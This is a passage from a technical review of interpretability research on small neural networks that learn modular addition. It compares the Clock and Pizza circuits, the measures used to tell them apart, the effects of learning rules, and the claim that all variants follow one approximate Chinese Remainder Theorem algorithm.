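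Model B can also use another algorithm, since its attention layer can compute the products. On this account, the two networks learn different algorithms because they can perform different operations easily.

The factor in a − b does not depend on this particular procedure. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats a and b alike must equal cos(w(a−b)/2) times some function of a + b. A network that adds its embeddings before any non-linear step therefore has this factor in the input to its hidden layer, whatever the later steps are. So they identify the Pizza by the pattern in the logits and leave the exact circuit open. This is sensible, but it means "the Pizza" names a family of circuits that share an output formula.

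### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The method works poorly when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come very close. At frequency 17, two numbers that differ by 26 are 29/59 of a turn apart. One such pair is 46 and 20, whose sum modulo 59 is 7.

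| Frequency k | Distance between 46 and 20, in turns | Factor \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29/59 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 19/59 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 23/59 | 0.34 |

At frequency 17, all 59 candidates score between −0.03 and 0.03, so this circle contributes almost nothing. The other two circles place the numbers differently and still favour the right answer. Summed over the three frequencies, the score is 0.896 for 7 and 0.822 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, 27 and 46, a margin of 0.074. For a pair with a = b, all three factors are 1 and the margin is 1.064, the same as the Clock's margin for every pair.

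So the formula gives the right answer for 46 + 20, but with about a fourteenth of the margin. A real network only approximates the formula, and with so small a margin, a slight error could produce the wrong answer.

Model A turned out to have a second remedy. Each of its three main circles had a companion, on which the numbers sat at twice the frequency. The midpoint on the companion circle equals cos(w(a−b)) times the point at angle w(a+b), where w still belongs to the main circle. That is already the right angle, so nothing needs doubling. The output weights reverse its sign, and the contribution to candidate c becomes

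−cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c))

For 46 and 20 at frequency 17, the first part of this expression is +0.999, so the companion circle adds nearly its full weight to the right answer's score, while the main circle adds almost nothing. When a = b, the first part is −1, so the companion circle lowers the right answer's score, and the network can give it only a small weight. When Zhong and colleagues ran Model A on one companion circle at a time, this formula explained about 97% of the variance in the logits.

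The companions seem to matter most early in training. After 600 passes through the data, removing one from a constant-attention network lowered the network's accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay later shrinks the companions, but did not test this directly.

### How Model A and Model B differ

Both networks solve the task, so accuracy cannot separate them. Zhong and colleagues defined two measures that can.

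Gradient symmetricity concerns how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings. Write Q(a,b,c) for the logit of candidate c and E(a) for the embedding of a. The gradient ∂Q/∂E(a) is a list of how fast the logit changes with each entry of that embedding. The measure is

s = average over (a,b,c) of sim(∂Q(a,b,c)/∂E(a), ∂Q(a,b,c)/∂E(b))

where sim(u,v) = u·v/(|u||v|) is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random triples. If a logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect, and s is 1. In an idealised Clock, the similarity for a single triple works out as cos(w(a−b)), which averages to 0 over the whole table.

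Model A scored 99.37%, which is hard to reconcile with the Clock. Model B scored 33.36%, which is clearly asymmetric but too far above 0 to match the ideal Clock either.

Distance irrelevance concerns the correct logit, L(a,b) = Q(a,b,a+b), with the sum taken modulo p:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L(a,a+d) across all a) / (standard deviation of L(a,b) across all pairs)

The numerator measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference d. In a perfect Pizza, the correct logit is the same for all such pairs, so q is 0. If the correct logit varied only with the answer a + b, q would be 1. Model A scored 0.17. Model B scored 0.85, which means that d accounts for at most 28% of the variance in its correct logits.

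In a perfect Clock, the correct logit is the same for every pair, so both standard deviations are 0 and q is undefined. For a network close to the Clock, q therefore reflects whatever irregularities remain. A high q is good evidence against the Pizza but much weaker evidence for the Clock. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the mark of the Pizza and high gradient symmetricity as grounds for ruling out the Clock, which leaves room for networks that are neither.

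Zhong and colleagues got more direct evidence from an ablation they call circle isolation. They kept only two principal components of the embeddings, which leaves one circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. Model A's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. They then compared all 205,379 logits with each formula.

| Circle kept in Model A | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
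|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| Frequency 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75% it explains in Model A does not show that it is close to correct. The Pizza formula leaves less than 1% unexplained, which is about as good as fits to trained networks get. This comparison is reported only for Model A.

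Isolating circles also changed which sums the networks got right. With only its first circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. Its accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles and to 100% with their companions included. The paper also gives 99.7% for the three main circles without their companions, which is hard to reconcile with the 91.4% unless the remaining small components of the embeddings matter too. Model B needed only three circles to reach 100%, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b.

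This ablation better distinguishes the two algorithms than the one in which Nanda and colleagues kept only functions of a + b, because it preserves any dependence on a − b. With a single circle, however, Model B's correct logit varied with a + b, although the Clock formula predicts no variation. Zhong and colleagues guess that Model B adds the angles almost perfectly and that only the final comparison with the candidates gets worse without the other circles.

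The case for calling Model A a Pizza is strong because it rests on a close fit and a pattern of errors that the formula predicts. Model B's label depends more on how the model differs from Model A, and later work has questioned whether networks like Model B add angles before the hidden layer at all.

### From one algorithm to the other

Two networks cannot show how common each algorithm is. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained many transformers between the two designs, using a setting α that they call the attention rate. If M is the table of attention weights that a network would normally use and J is a table of ones, the network uses

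M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The attention is constant when α = 0, as in Model A, and ordinary when α = 1, as in Model B. In one set of runs they kept the width (the length of the embeddings) at 128 and drew α at random. In another they also varied the width from 32 to 512. They trained each network on 80% of the pairs for 20,000 passes and discarded the minority that did not reach 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

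Among networks with circular embeddings, those with a low attention rate mostly resembled the Pizza and those with a high rate mostly resembled the Clock. The attention rate separating the two rose almost linearly with network width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a wider network benefits less from attention because its linear layers operate on longer vectors, while each attention weight remains a single number.

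If they are right, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. They tried this at width 1,024 and, after several attempts, got a network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This suggests that a network able to multiply does not have to use the Clock. But one success after several attempts is weak evidence of how often this happens.

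The pattern also appeared with a smoother function in place of ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added after them.

The boundary between the two algorithms is less clear. Zhong and colleagues write of sharp transitions, but they also describe a continuous change and suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They give the typical distance irrelevance as 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock, yet they use 0.6 as the cut-off between the two. A single network can also change during training. One with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, which then gradually faded.

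Networks that agree on every answer can still have logits with quite different structures, but the points above weaken the idea of two separate kinds of network. If intermediate cases are common, "Clock" and "Pizza" may describe two ends of a range.

### Networks that fit neither description

Zhong and colleagues restricted this comparison to networks with circular embeddings, which excluded most of the networks they trained. To measure circularity, they found the single frequency that accounted for the largest share of the variation in each of the first four principal components, then averaged the four shares. They counted a network as circular if the average was at least 99.5%.

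Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed, as did 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. The other networks also solved the task, but their embeddings, when plotted, included straight lines and looping three-dimensional curves. If each shape reflects a different algorithm, the variety goes well beyond Clocks and Pizzas. Zhong and colleagues list "non-circular" as a further type of algorithm but leave its analysis to future work.

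However, an odd-looking embedding is weak evidence of an unfamiliar algorithm. Principal components separate directions by how much the embeddings spread along them. If a network has two circles of nearly equal size, the components can mix their frequencies, and two perfect circles can then fail the circularity test. A plot can also be misleading when each component is a clean wave. If its two axes show waves of different frequencies, the points trace a looping Lissajous curve, even though each frequency has a proper circle in another plane of the embedding.

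A Fourier transform avoids the problem because it measures each frequency separately. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), which studies networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, uses it instead of principal components for this reason. The 34.31% is therefore a poor estimate of how many networks use circles, although it reliably gives the share that passed a strict test. Some of the networks that failed the test may still do something new, but a picture of their embeddings can't establish that on its own.

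### Changing how the network learns

Zhong and colleagues varied the design of the network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the design the same and changed the learning rule. They define a learning rule as a method for computing a learning signal for each neuron, combined with an optimiser, which turns the signals into changes of the weights. The usual method is backpropagation, which traces the error back through the network, and a common optimiser is Adam.

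Sager and colleagues mainly used networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, trained on 60% of the table for p = 31. They compared Adam with eight other optimisers and with deep feedback control, in which a controller nudges the output towards the target and each layer learns from the correction. They also designed credit equalisation, a rule that rescales the learning signals of all neurons in the first hidden layer to the same size without changing their directions.

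Some learning rules never led to grokking. With feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random weights, the network memorised its training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near 0% for 15,000 passes. The same happened with an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient.

Where networks did generalise, the learning rule affected how many neurons they used. Sager and colleagues measured this with an effective number of neurons, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. It ranges from 1, when only one neuron has any outgoing weights, to 256, when all 256 neurons have equal ones. Adam gave about 154, with some 84 neurons nearly unused, while deep feedback control gave about 235 and credit equalisation 254. Test accuracy was slightly lower with equalisation, at 97.6% compared with 99.8%.

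The explanation involves weight decay, which in these networks shrinks any neuron whose learning signal is too weak to offset it. When Sager and colleagues reduced the decay for weakly trained neurons without changing their learning signals, the work spread across more neurons, just as it did with equalisation. They also switched a network that had already grokked from Adam to credit equalisation. Within 300 passes, its effective number of neurons rose from 60% of the layer to over 95%, while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

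These differences have practical effects. Sager and colleagues removed neurons from each network, starting with those that had the smallest outgoing weights. The network trained with Adam kept its accuracy above 90% until 62% of its neurons had been removed, compared with only 20% for the equalised network. Adam's network also adapted to subtraction faster, in 640 passes compared with 1,540, largely because it could use its unused neurons. But it was less robust to losing neurons at random. Sager and colleagues regard all these differences as variation at the level of implementation, described earlier, and consider the algorithm to be the same.

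One test of whether the algorithm stays the same is how well a sum of waves in a + b − c, the form of the Clock's score, fits the logits. It explained 57% of their variance with Adam, 42% with credit equalisation and 90% with deep feedback control. The first two figures are far below the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. Still, in the Adam and equalised networks, the fitted waves alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The part of the logits that the waves did not explain had a correlation of only 0.235 between Adam networks trained from different starting weights, so there is little sign of a second method that they all share.

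The evidence against the Pizza is much clearer. Adding the Pizza's formula to the fit raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial logits made with that formula. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network trained with Adam, credit equalisation or deep feedback control, and above 0.97 for the other rules that grokked. Random noise unrelated to a − b would score about 0.98 at p = 31.

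These values do not show that the networks learned the Clock, or that the Pizza is rare. Sager and colleagues fed the two numbers into the network side by side, so each first-layer neuron had separate weights for a and b. Zhong and colleagues had already found very high distance irrelevance in simple networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, and could not explain why adding the embeddings gave such different results.

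*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the Clock and Pizza networks. It computes gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance over every triple (a,b,c) for many networks trained at p = 59. Simple networks that add the embeddings had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, while those that concatenate them had the reverse. Neither measure could always distinguish transformers with constant attention from those with ordinary attention, because their values overlapped. The paper's explanation is that the measures detect whether the two phases inside each neuron are equal.

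The reason is visible in a simple neuron, one whose preactivation is a cosine in a plus a cosine in b at the same frequency. With phases φ and θ,

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + θ) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2 + (φ−θ)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2 + (φ+θ)/2)

If a network adds the embeddings first, every neuron applies the same weights to both, so φ = θ. All neurons of one frequency then respond weakly to the same values of a − b, and the logits keep the Pizza's factor. With separate weights, φ − θ can differ from neuron to neuron. A value of a − b that produces a weak response in one neuron then produces a strong one in another, so the dependence on a − b largely averages out across many neurons.

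One would therefore expect high distance irrelevance from the input format Sager and colleagues chose, whichever learning rule trains the network. The networks in these checks have no attention, so they cannot use it to multiply, as the Clock is supposed to do in Model B. The results are good evidence that changing the learning rule does not turn this kind of network into a Pizza, but they do not show whether it could do so in a network that adds its embeddings, where the Pizza normally appears.

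## The case that the variants share one abstract algorithm

If the phases inside each neuron decide whether a network looks like a Clock or a Pizza, the two may not be separate algorithms. Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention all follow one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They began with the exact theorem and loosened it when trained networks did not fit.

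### The exact theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. The remainders on division by 7 and by 13 then determine any number from 0 to 90, so one addition modulo 91 splits into two smaller ones. For example, 45 + 56 is 101, or 10 modulo 91:

| | Modulo 7 | Modulo 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 | 6 |
| 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 3 | 10 |

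The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 form the coset {3, 10, 17, …, 87}. Those with remainder 10 modulo 13 form the coset {10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75, 88}. The seven members of the second coset all have different remainders modulo 7, so exactly one of them, 10, is also in the first. (The paper uses the same two cosets, but its main text misprints the second modulus as 3.)

Waves can carry this information. With p = 91, a cosine of frequency 13 depends only on the remainder modulo 7, and a cosine of frequency 7 depends only on the remainder modulo 13. McCracken and colleagues sketch a network with one neuron for each coset, active only when the answer is in that coset. The candidate in both active cosets gets the highest logit. The sketch needs neurons that already respond to a + b. A neuron that receives one wave in a and one in b cannot do this alone. Both waves average to zero over the pairs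 that share an answer, so the neuron's average input is the same for every answer. It therefore cannot be on for all pairs with one answer and off for all other pairs.

McCracken and colleagues expected networks trained with a composite modulus to learn the exact theorem. The networks often learned a frequency with exact cosets, but usually only one, alongside frequencies that had none. In one network with p = 91, the groups of neurons had main frequencies 35, 42, 25 and 8. Frequencies 35 and 42 are multiples of 7, so they give only the remainder modulo 13 and leave seven candidates tied. The network must separate those seven using frequencies 25 and 8, which share no factor with 91 and so have no exact cosets.

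### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

The looser version rests on two definitions. A simple neuron has the preactivation

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

and its output weight for candidate c is a positive multiple of

cos(w(c − s − t))

The shifts s and t are the neuron's phases, written as positions on the number circle. The neuron's input is highest when a = s and b = t, and its output weight is highest for c = s + t, the correct answer for that pair. The formula covers both Pizzas, where s and t are equal in every neuron, and networks where they differ. *interpreting modular addition in mlps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar account. In its example, a neuron that is active when a has a remainder of about 1 and b a remainder of about 2 on division by 5 boosts candidates with a remainder of about 3.

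The second definition concerns which numbers are neighbours on the circle. If the frequency k shares no factor with p, there is a step size d for which k·d leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Adding d to a number then moves it 1/p of a turn, to the next place on the circle. (If k and p share a factor, one divides both by their greatest common factor before finding d.) An approximate coset around c is an unbroken run of neighbours:

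{c − i·d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + j·d}

McCracken and colleagues illustrate the idea with frequency 11. At p = 66, 11 divides the modulus, so the 66 numbers occupy only six places, with 11 numbers at each. At p = 67 every number has its own place. Since 6 × 11 is one less than 67, adding 6 moves a number back by 1/67 of a turn, so multiples of 6 that were in the same place are now side by side. The cosine of frequency 11 takes these values:

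| x | 0 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| p = 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.892 | 0.592 | −0.999 |

ReLU would keep 33 numbers in both cases. At p = 66 these are three complete cosets, with values of 1 or 0.5. At p = 67 the values fall off gradually on either side of 0.

The earlier example of 20 + 50 = 11 modulo 59 shows how approximate cosets single out an answer. At each of its three frequencies, 11 has different neighbours:

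| Frequency | Neighbours differ by | 11 and the two nearest numbers on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 56, 4, **11**, 18, 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 30, 50, **11**, 31, 51 |
| 44 | 4 | 3, 7, **11**, 15, 19 |

Only 11 is in all three sets. This stays true until each set includes twelve numbers on either side (25 of the 59 numbers), when 7 and 15 are also in all three.

An important difference from the exact theorem is that, with a prime modulus, a single frequency already ranks the right answer first, though only by a small margin. In the theorem, knowing the remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 candidates exactly tied, so the other remainder is needed. Each frequency is therefore more like an approximate solution to the whole problem than a solution to one part of it, and different frequencies have different near misses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the template a divide-and-conquer algorithm, which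 seems to me to describe the exact theorem better than it describes what networks do at p = 59.

### How many neurons make one score

A single simple neuron predicts the answer poorly. If its phases are random, it is active for about half of all pairs, and for half of those its output weight for the right answer is negative. Suppose a and b are both 80° past the positions where its input is largest. Its input is then 2 cos 80°, or about 0.35, so it is active, but its output weight for a + b is cos 160°, or about −0.94.

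The sum over many neurons still gives the right answer, because each neuron activates most strongly near a = s and b = t. On average, each neuron adds 4/(3π²), about 0.135, to the right answer and 0.135·cos x to a candidate at angle x from it, which is the Clock's score. Wang and colleagues prove that a network of such neurons with independent random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Their proof allows any non-zero frequencies, including the same one for every neuron.

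Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, calculated the same average and a variance of 0.232. The typical deviation is therefore more than three times the average, and a network needs many neurons to cancel it. Swaroop also built such networks for p = 97 without training them, and their accuracy was 4% with 16 neurons, 75% with 128 and 99.99% with 512.

### How many frequencies a network needs

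Since one frequency is enough for the right answer, the reason to use more is the margin. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of m cosines of equal size, with frequencies drawn at random:

h(c) = cos(w₁(c − a − b)) + … + cos(wₘ(c − a − b))

The right answer scores m. Their theorem has two adjustable parameters, a success probability ρ and a margin parameter δ, both between 0 and 1. If

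m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm.

For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.155 + 3.219 = 11.374 and the denominator is 3.447 − 1 = 2.447. The ratio is 4.65, so the theorem requires five frequencies. With five, the margin is above 0.5 in at least nine draws out of ten.

The proof considers a wrong answer that is off by e. Frequency k lowers its score by 1 − cos(2πke/p), so the total loss is small only if e lies close to 0 on every circle at once. The m frequencies, each divided by p, are the coordinates of one point in an m-dimensional cube. For each e, the points that give too small a margin lie in a collection of small balls with total volume

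(δm/2π)^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. This volume does not depend on e. There are about p/2 errors to rule out, since being off by e and by −e has the same effect, so the bad region takes up at most p/2 times this volume. Each extra frequency shrinks the volume by a roughly constant factor, whereas a larger p only adds errors in proportion. The number of frequencies therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of p:

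| p | Frequencies required (ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.1) | All frequencies, ⌊p/2⌋ |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5 | 29 |
| 113 | 6 | 56 |
| 977 | 7 | 488 |
| 4,999 | 9 | 2,499 |

McCracken and colleagues describe the argument as a heuristic. It treats the frequencies as continuous and replaces each cosine with an approximation that holds only near its peak. At p = 59 the formula overestimates how many frequencies are needed, because a direct count shows that four random frequencies give a margin above 0.4 in more than 90% of draws. The free choice of ρ and δ is a bigger limitation. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156 the requirement becomes m > ln p, or about 4.5 for p near 90, which agrees with the number of groups they found in trained networks. Other choices would give other numbers, so the theorem supports logarithmic growth but does not predict a particular count.

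Trained networks also learn better combinations of frequencies than random selection would produce. Across 100,000 seeds at p = 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned frequency 1 or 4. Numbers that are very close at frequency 2 are also close at frequency 4, so the two frequencies would share many near misses.

### Networks that use every frequency

Networks with one hidden layer and no embedding, whose hidden neurons receive the one-hot vectors directly, use all the frequencies rather than only some. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the neurons in such a network are spread evenly over them. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the margin-maximisation result to sums of more than two numbers. For four numbers at p = 47, the theorem requires 2,944 neurons,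 and a trained network of that size used all 23 frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested every modulus from 59 to 66 and found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies. This explains a mismatch in earlier work, because the transformers with only a handful of frequencies all had embeddings. They acknowledge that it is unknown why an embedding has this effect. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found six to eight frequencies in networks that read their inputs one after another, and also does not identify the cause.

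Further layers reduce the count slightly more, yet the deeper networks have larger margins. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that later layers correct the first layer's errors by repeating its work. Their theorem also leaves open how many neurons each frequency needs. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) proves that, for large moduli p, some ReLU network with on the order of log p neurons computes the whole table with a margin. Trained networks use far more. The plain networks in the scaling experiments had 8p hidden neurons.

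These results limit the claim of universality. McCracken and colleagues' template requires the number of frequencies to grow with log p. Networks with one hidden layer and no embeddings fit the rest of the template but don't meet this condition, so they belong to the family only if one drops it.

### Tests on trained networks

The main empirical claim is that neurons in the first hidden layer are simple. McCracken and colleagues examined Model A and Model B themselves, and a plain network. After they relabelled the inputs so that neighbours on the circle came in order, sample neurons from all three had the same preactivation pattern, a single cosine that completes one cycle.

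They also trained 500 networks of each design at four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, at p = 59. Some neurons contained a weaker second frequency, but a single wave fitted better as the width increased. A minority of neurons mix frequencies more heavily. These neurons appeared in about a quarter of runs at p = 91, but in the network that McCracken and colleagues examined, removing all four neurons in such a group hardly changed the accuracy.

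In the most demanding test, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fitted waves. They varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0025 and the weight decay over an even wider range, with ten seeds per setting and one to four hidden layers. A setting passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy after the replacement. Plain networks passed in most settings, even when every neuron in every layer was replaced with a sum of waves in a and in b. In transformers, these sums were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report the same division between the first and later layers.

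This is good evidence that periodic first-layer neurons are enough to preserve the answers across very different training conditions, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the waves. In the networks Swaroop trained at p = 97, which had 256 ReLU neurons and no embedding, most neurons had input weights close to square waves, nearly constant at a high value for half of each cycle and at a low value for the other half. The trained networks averaged 99.98% on the held-out pairs. They scored 99.92% with ideal square waves as input weights and cosines as output weights, and 99.96% with cosines for both. Accuracy therefore barely differed between the two shapes. The quality of the fit differs more, because a single cosine explains only 81% of the variance of a perfect square wave. The very close first-layer fits that McCracken and colleagues report are therefore stronger evidence about the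 waves' shape than the preserved accuracy is.

Square waves don't meet the definition of a simple neuron, but they fit the idea of approximate cosets rather well. A square wave takes one value on half the circle and another value on the other half, so it is closer to an exact coset than a cosine is.

McCracken and colleagues tested whether the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with the modulus, using moduli from 3 to 4,999 for plain networks and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely, and Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues add that the curves for constant and ordinary attention are nearly identical. For plain networks, however, the learning rate also fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 as the modulus grew, and weight decay fell by a factor of 10,000. Larger networks may well need lower values, but width and depth affect the number of frequencies,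 so training settings might too. The results therefore fit logarithmic growth without establishing that the modulus causes it.

The evidence on exact cosets is mixed. In 5,000 networks trained at p = 66, frequencies with exact cosets were more common than others. Frequencies 22 and 33, which give the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 2, also needed fewer neurons. At p = 91, across 100,000 seeds, no such preference appeared. McCracken and colleagues count both results as strong evidence, the first that networks behave as the theorem describes and the second that they do the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Each reading is reasonable, but if both outcomes support the template, neither tests it well. Networks may benefit from learning exact cosets only when there are very few of them. There can be as few as two or three at p = 66, but there are at least seven at p = 91.

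### What the template rules out

One of the paper's theorems states that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets containing the right answer. This adds little to the assumption that neurons are periodic, because a run of neighbours of any length can be an approximate coset, and a wave is positive on exactly such a run. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the experiments that look for periodic neurons.

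The template excludes some ways of adding modulo p, such as looking up the answer in a stored table or computing the ordinary sum and subtracting p when necessary. It would be evidence against the template if a network generalised with first-layer neurons that were not periodic, or if replacing those neurons with waves destroyed its accuracy. For networks with embeddings, so would a number of frequencies that grew in proportion to p. These tests don't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, however, because both pass them. Explained variance doesn't separate them sharply either. Sager and colleagues found that the Pizza's formula explains 81% of the variance in an artificial Clock, and vice versa.

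The parts of the template can be present in a network that gets almost every held-out pair wrong. Swaroop trained networks with 30% of the training labels changed at random. The networks scored 0.40% on the held-out pairs, below the 1% expected from guessing. Their most periodic neurons still had matching frequencies for a, b and c, and output phases equal to the sum of the input phases. When Swaroop replaced all the weights with ideal waves, using only the frequencies and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%. So finding such neurons is not enough to show that a network gets its answers from them. One also has to show that the waves dominate the logits, which is why the replacement tests on accurate networks matter.

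*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an explanation without first working out what that explanation is. The paper demonstrates the method on toy models and pre-trained language models. Applying it to Clock and Pizza networks could help check whether they share one abstract algorithm, because the method doesn't depend on the wave template.

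### Embeddings that do not form circles

The many networks with non-circular embeddings could be exceptions. McCracken and colleagues attribute the non-circular shapes to plotting principal components with different frequencies against each other, and say this answers all the open questions that Zhong and colleagues left about them. In the network with p = 91 described above, the first two components both had frequency 35. Plotted against each other, they put the numbers at 13 points on a circle, with seven numbers at each point. Other pairs of components with a shared frequency also gave circles, and pairs with different frequencies gave looping curves.

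This explanation is convincing for the network they show, but they do not count how many of Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks it covers. Their wider experiments offer some indirect support. Simple waves fitted most first-layer neurons in the networks at four widths, which were selected for near-perfect accuracy but not for circularity. A persuasive exception would have to be a network whose embeddings remain irregular after a Fourier transform, and nobody seems to have found one.

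### Other operations

The template's predictions are riskier outside modular addition. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group operation will learn exact or approximate coset circuits, as others had reported for permutations. Their own experiments covered only addition, so the cases between addition and permutations remained open.

Later work by overlapping teams supports the conjecture in two of these cases. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to add lists of numbers entry by entry modulo a prime, and found a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues studied networks trained to combine the rotations and reflections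 of regular polygons, and found that preactivations were concentrated on cosets and approximate cosets. Both results extend the earlier work, though the flexible definition of an approximate coset makes finding support for the conjecture easier here too.

### The comparison with breadth-first search

McCracken and colleagues defend the level of abstraction by comparing their template to breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer may store the waiting points in a linked list and another in a queue, and the compiled programs may look very different, but both are breadth-first search. They argue that Clock and Pizza circuits are likewise two ways of computing the features that one algorithm needs. They define a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network,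 whereas earlier work used the word for the circuit at a single frequency.

The analogy is fair in that few people would call two programs different algorithms because they store a list differently. But the template is defined much more loosely than breadth-first search, which differs from depth-first search in the order it visits points, even when both reach all the same ones.

The analogy also works less well for a network's outputs. A program can store its list differently and still make its visits in the same order, but changing a Clock into a Pizza alters the logits, even though the answers stay the same. The template includes the frequencies, which indicate which wrong answers will come close, but it does not indicate which sums are most at risk of error. In an idealised Pizza these are sums such as 46 + 20, whereas in a Clock no sum is more at risk than another. Predicting where a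 small disturbance would cause an error therefore still requires knowing which of the two circuits the network has.

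## The case that the evidence fits more than one algorithm

The disputes over Clocks, Pizzas and approximate cosets mostly assume that each network has one right description, which enough analysis would find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. For a single network, they found tens of thousands of explanations that met the usual standards. They studied Boolean functions rather than modular addition with a large modulus, though one of those functions, XOR, is addition modulo 2.

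### Identifiability

The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one set of values for its parameters. Suppose every measurement equals α + β plus random noise. Enough measurements will determine the sum to any desired precision, but α = 1 and β = 4 will always fit exactly as well as α = 2 and β = 3. Separating α from β requires a different kind of measurement or a further assumption.

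Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations of networks. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with a mapping from parts of the network to the algorithm's intermediate values. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes for a given behaviour and given standards of success. Two explanations are incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if they map the same algorithm to different parts of the network. Choosing between incompatible explanations is harder here than when inferring an algorithm from answers alone, because researchers can already see and change every neuron and so have no further access to gain.

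### Two ways to search for an algorithm

Some researchers first look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and then interpret it. A good circuit reproduces the network's answers on its own. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's. To interpret the circuit, the researcher assigns a meaning to each of its neurons. These meanings must be consistent, so that translating the neurons' activations into the algorithm's values and then running the algorithm's next step gives the same result as running the network's next step and then translating.

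Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. They need an alignment, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as a set of neurons for each variable of the algorithm, plus a function that translates those neurons' activations into the variable's values. In the theory of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a good alignment requires the algorithm and the network to behave alike when researchers change their internal states, as well as when they run undisturbed.

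The usual test of an alignment is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the values of the neurons aligned with a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, and overwrites those neurons with the recorded values during the run. The researcher does the same with the algorithm, replacing the variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer, so a perfect alignment scores 1.

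### Two algorithms in one small network

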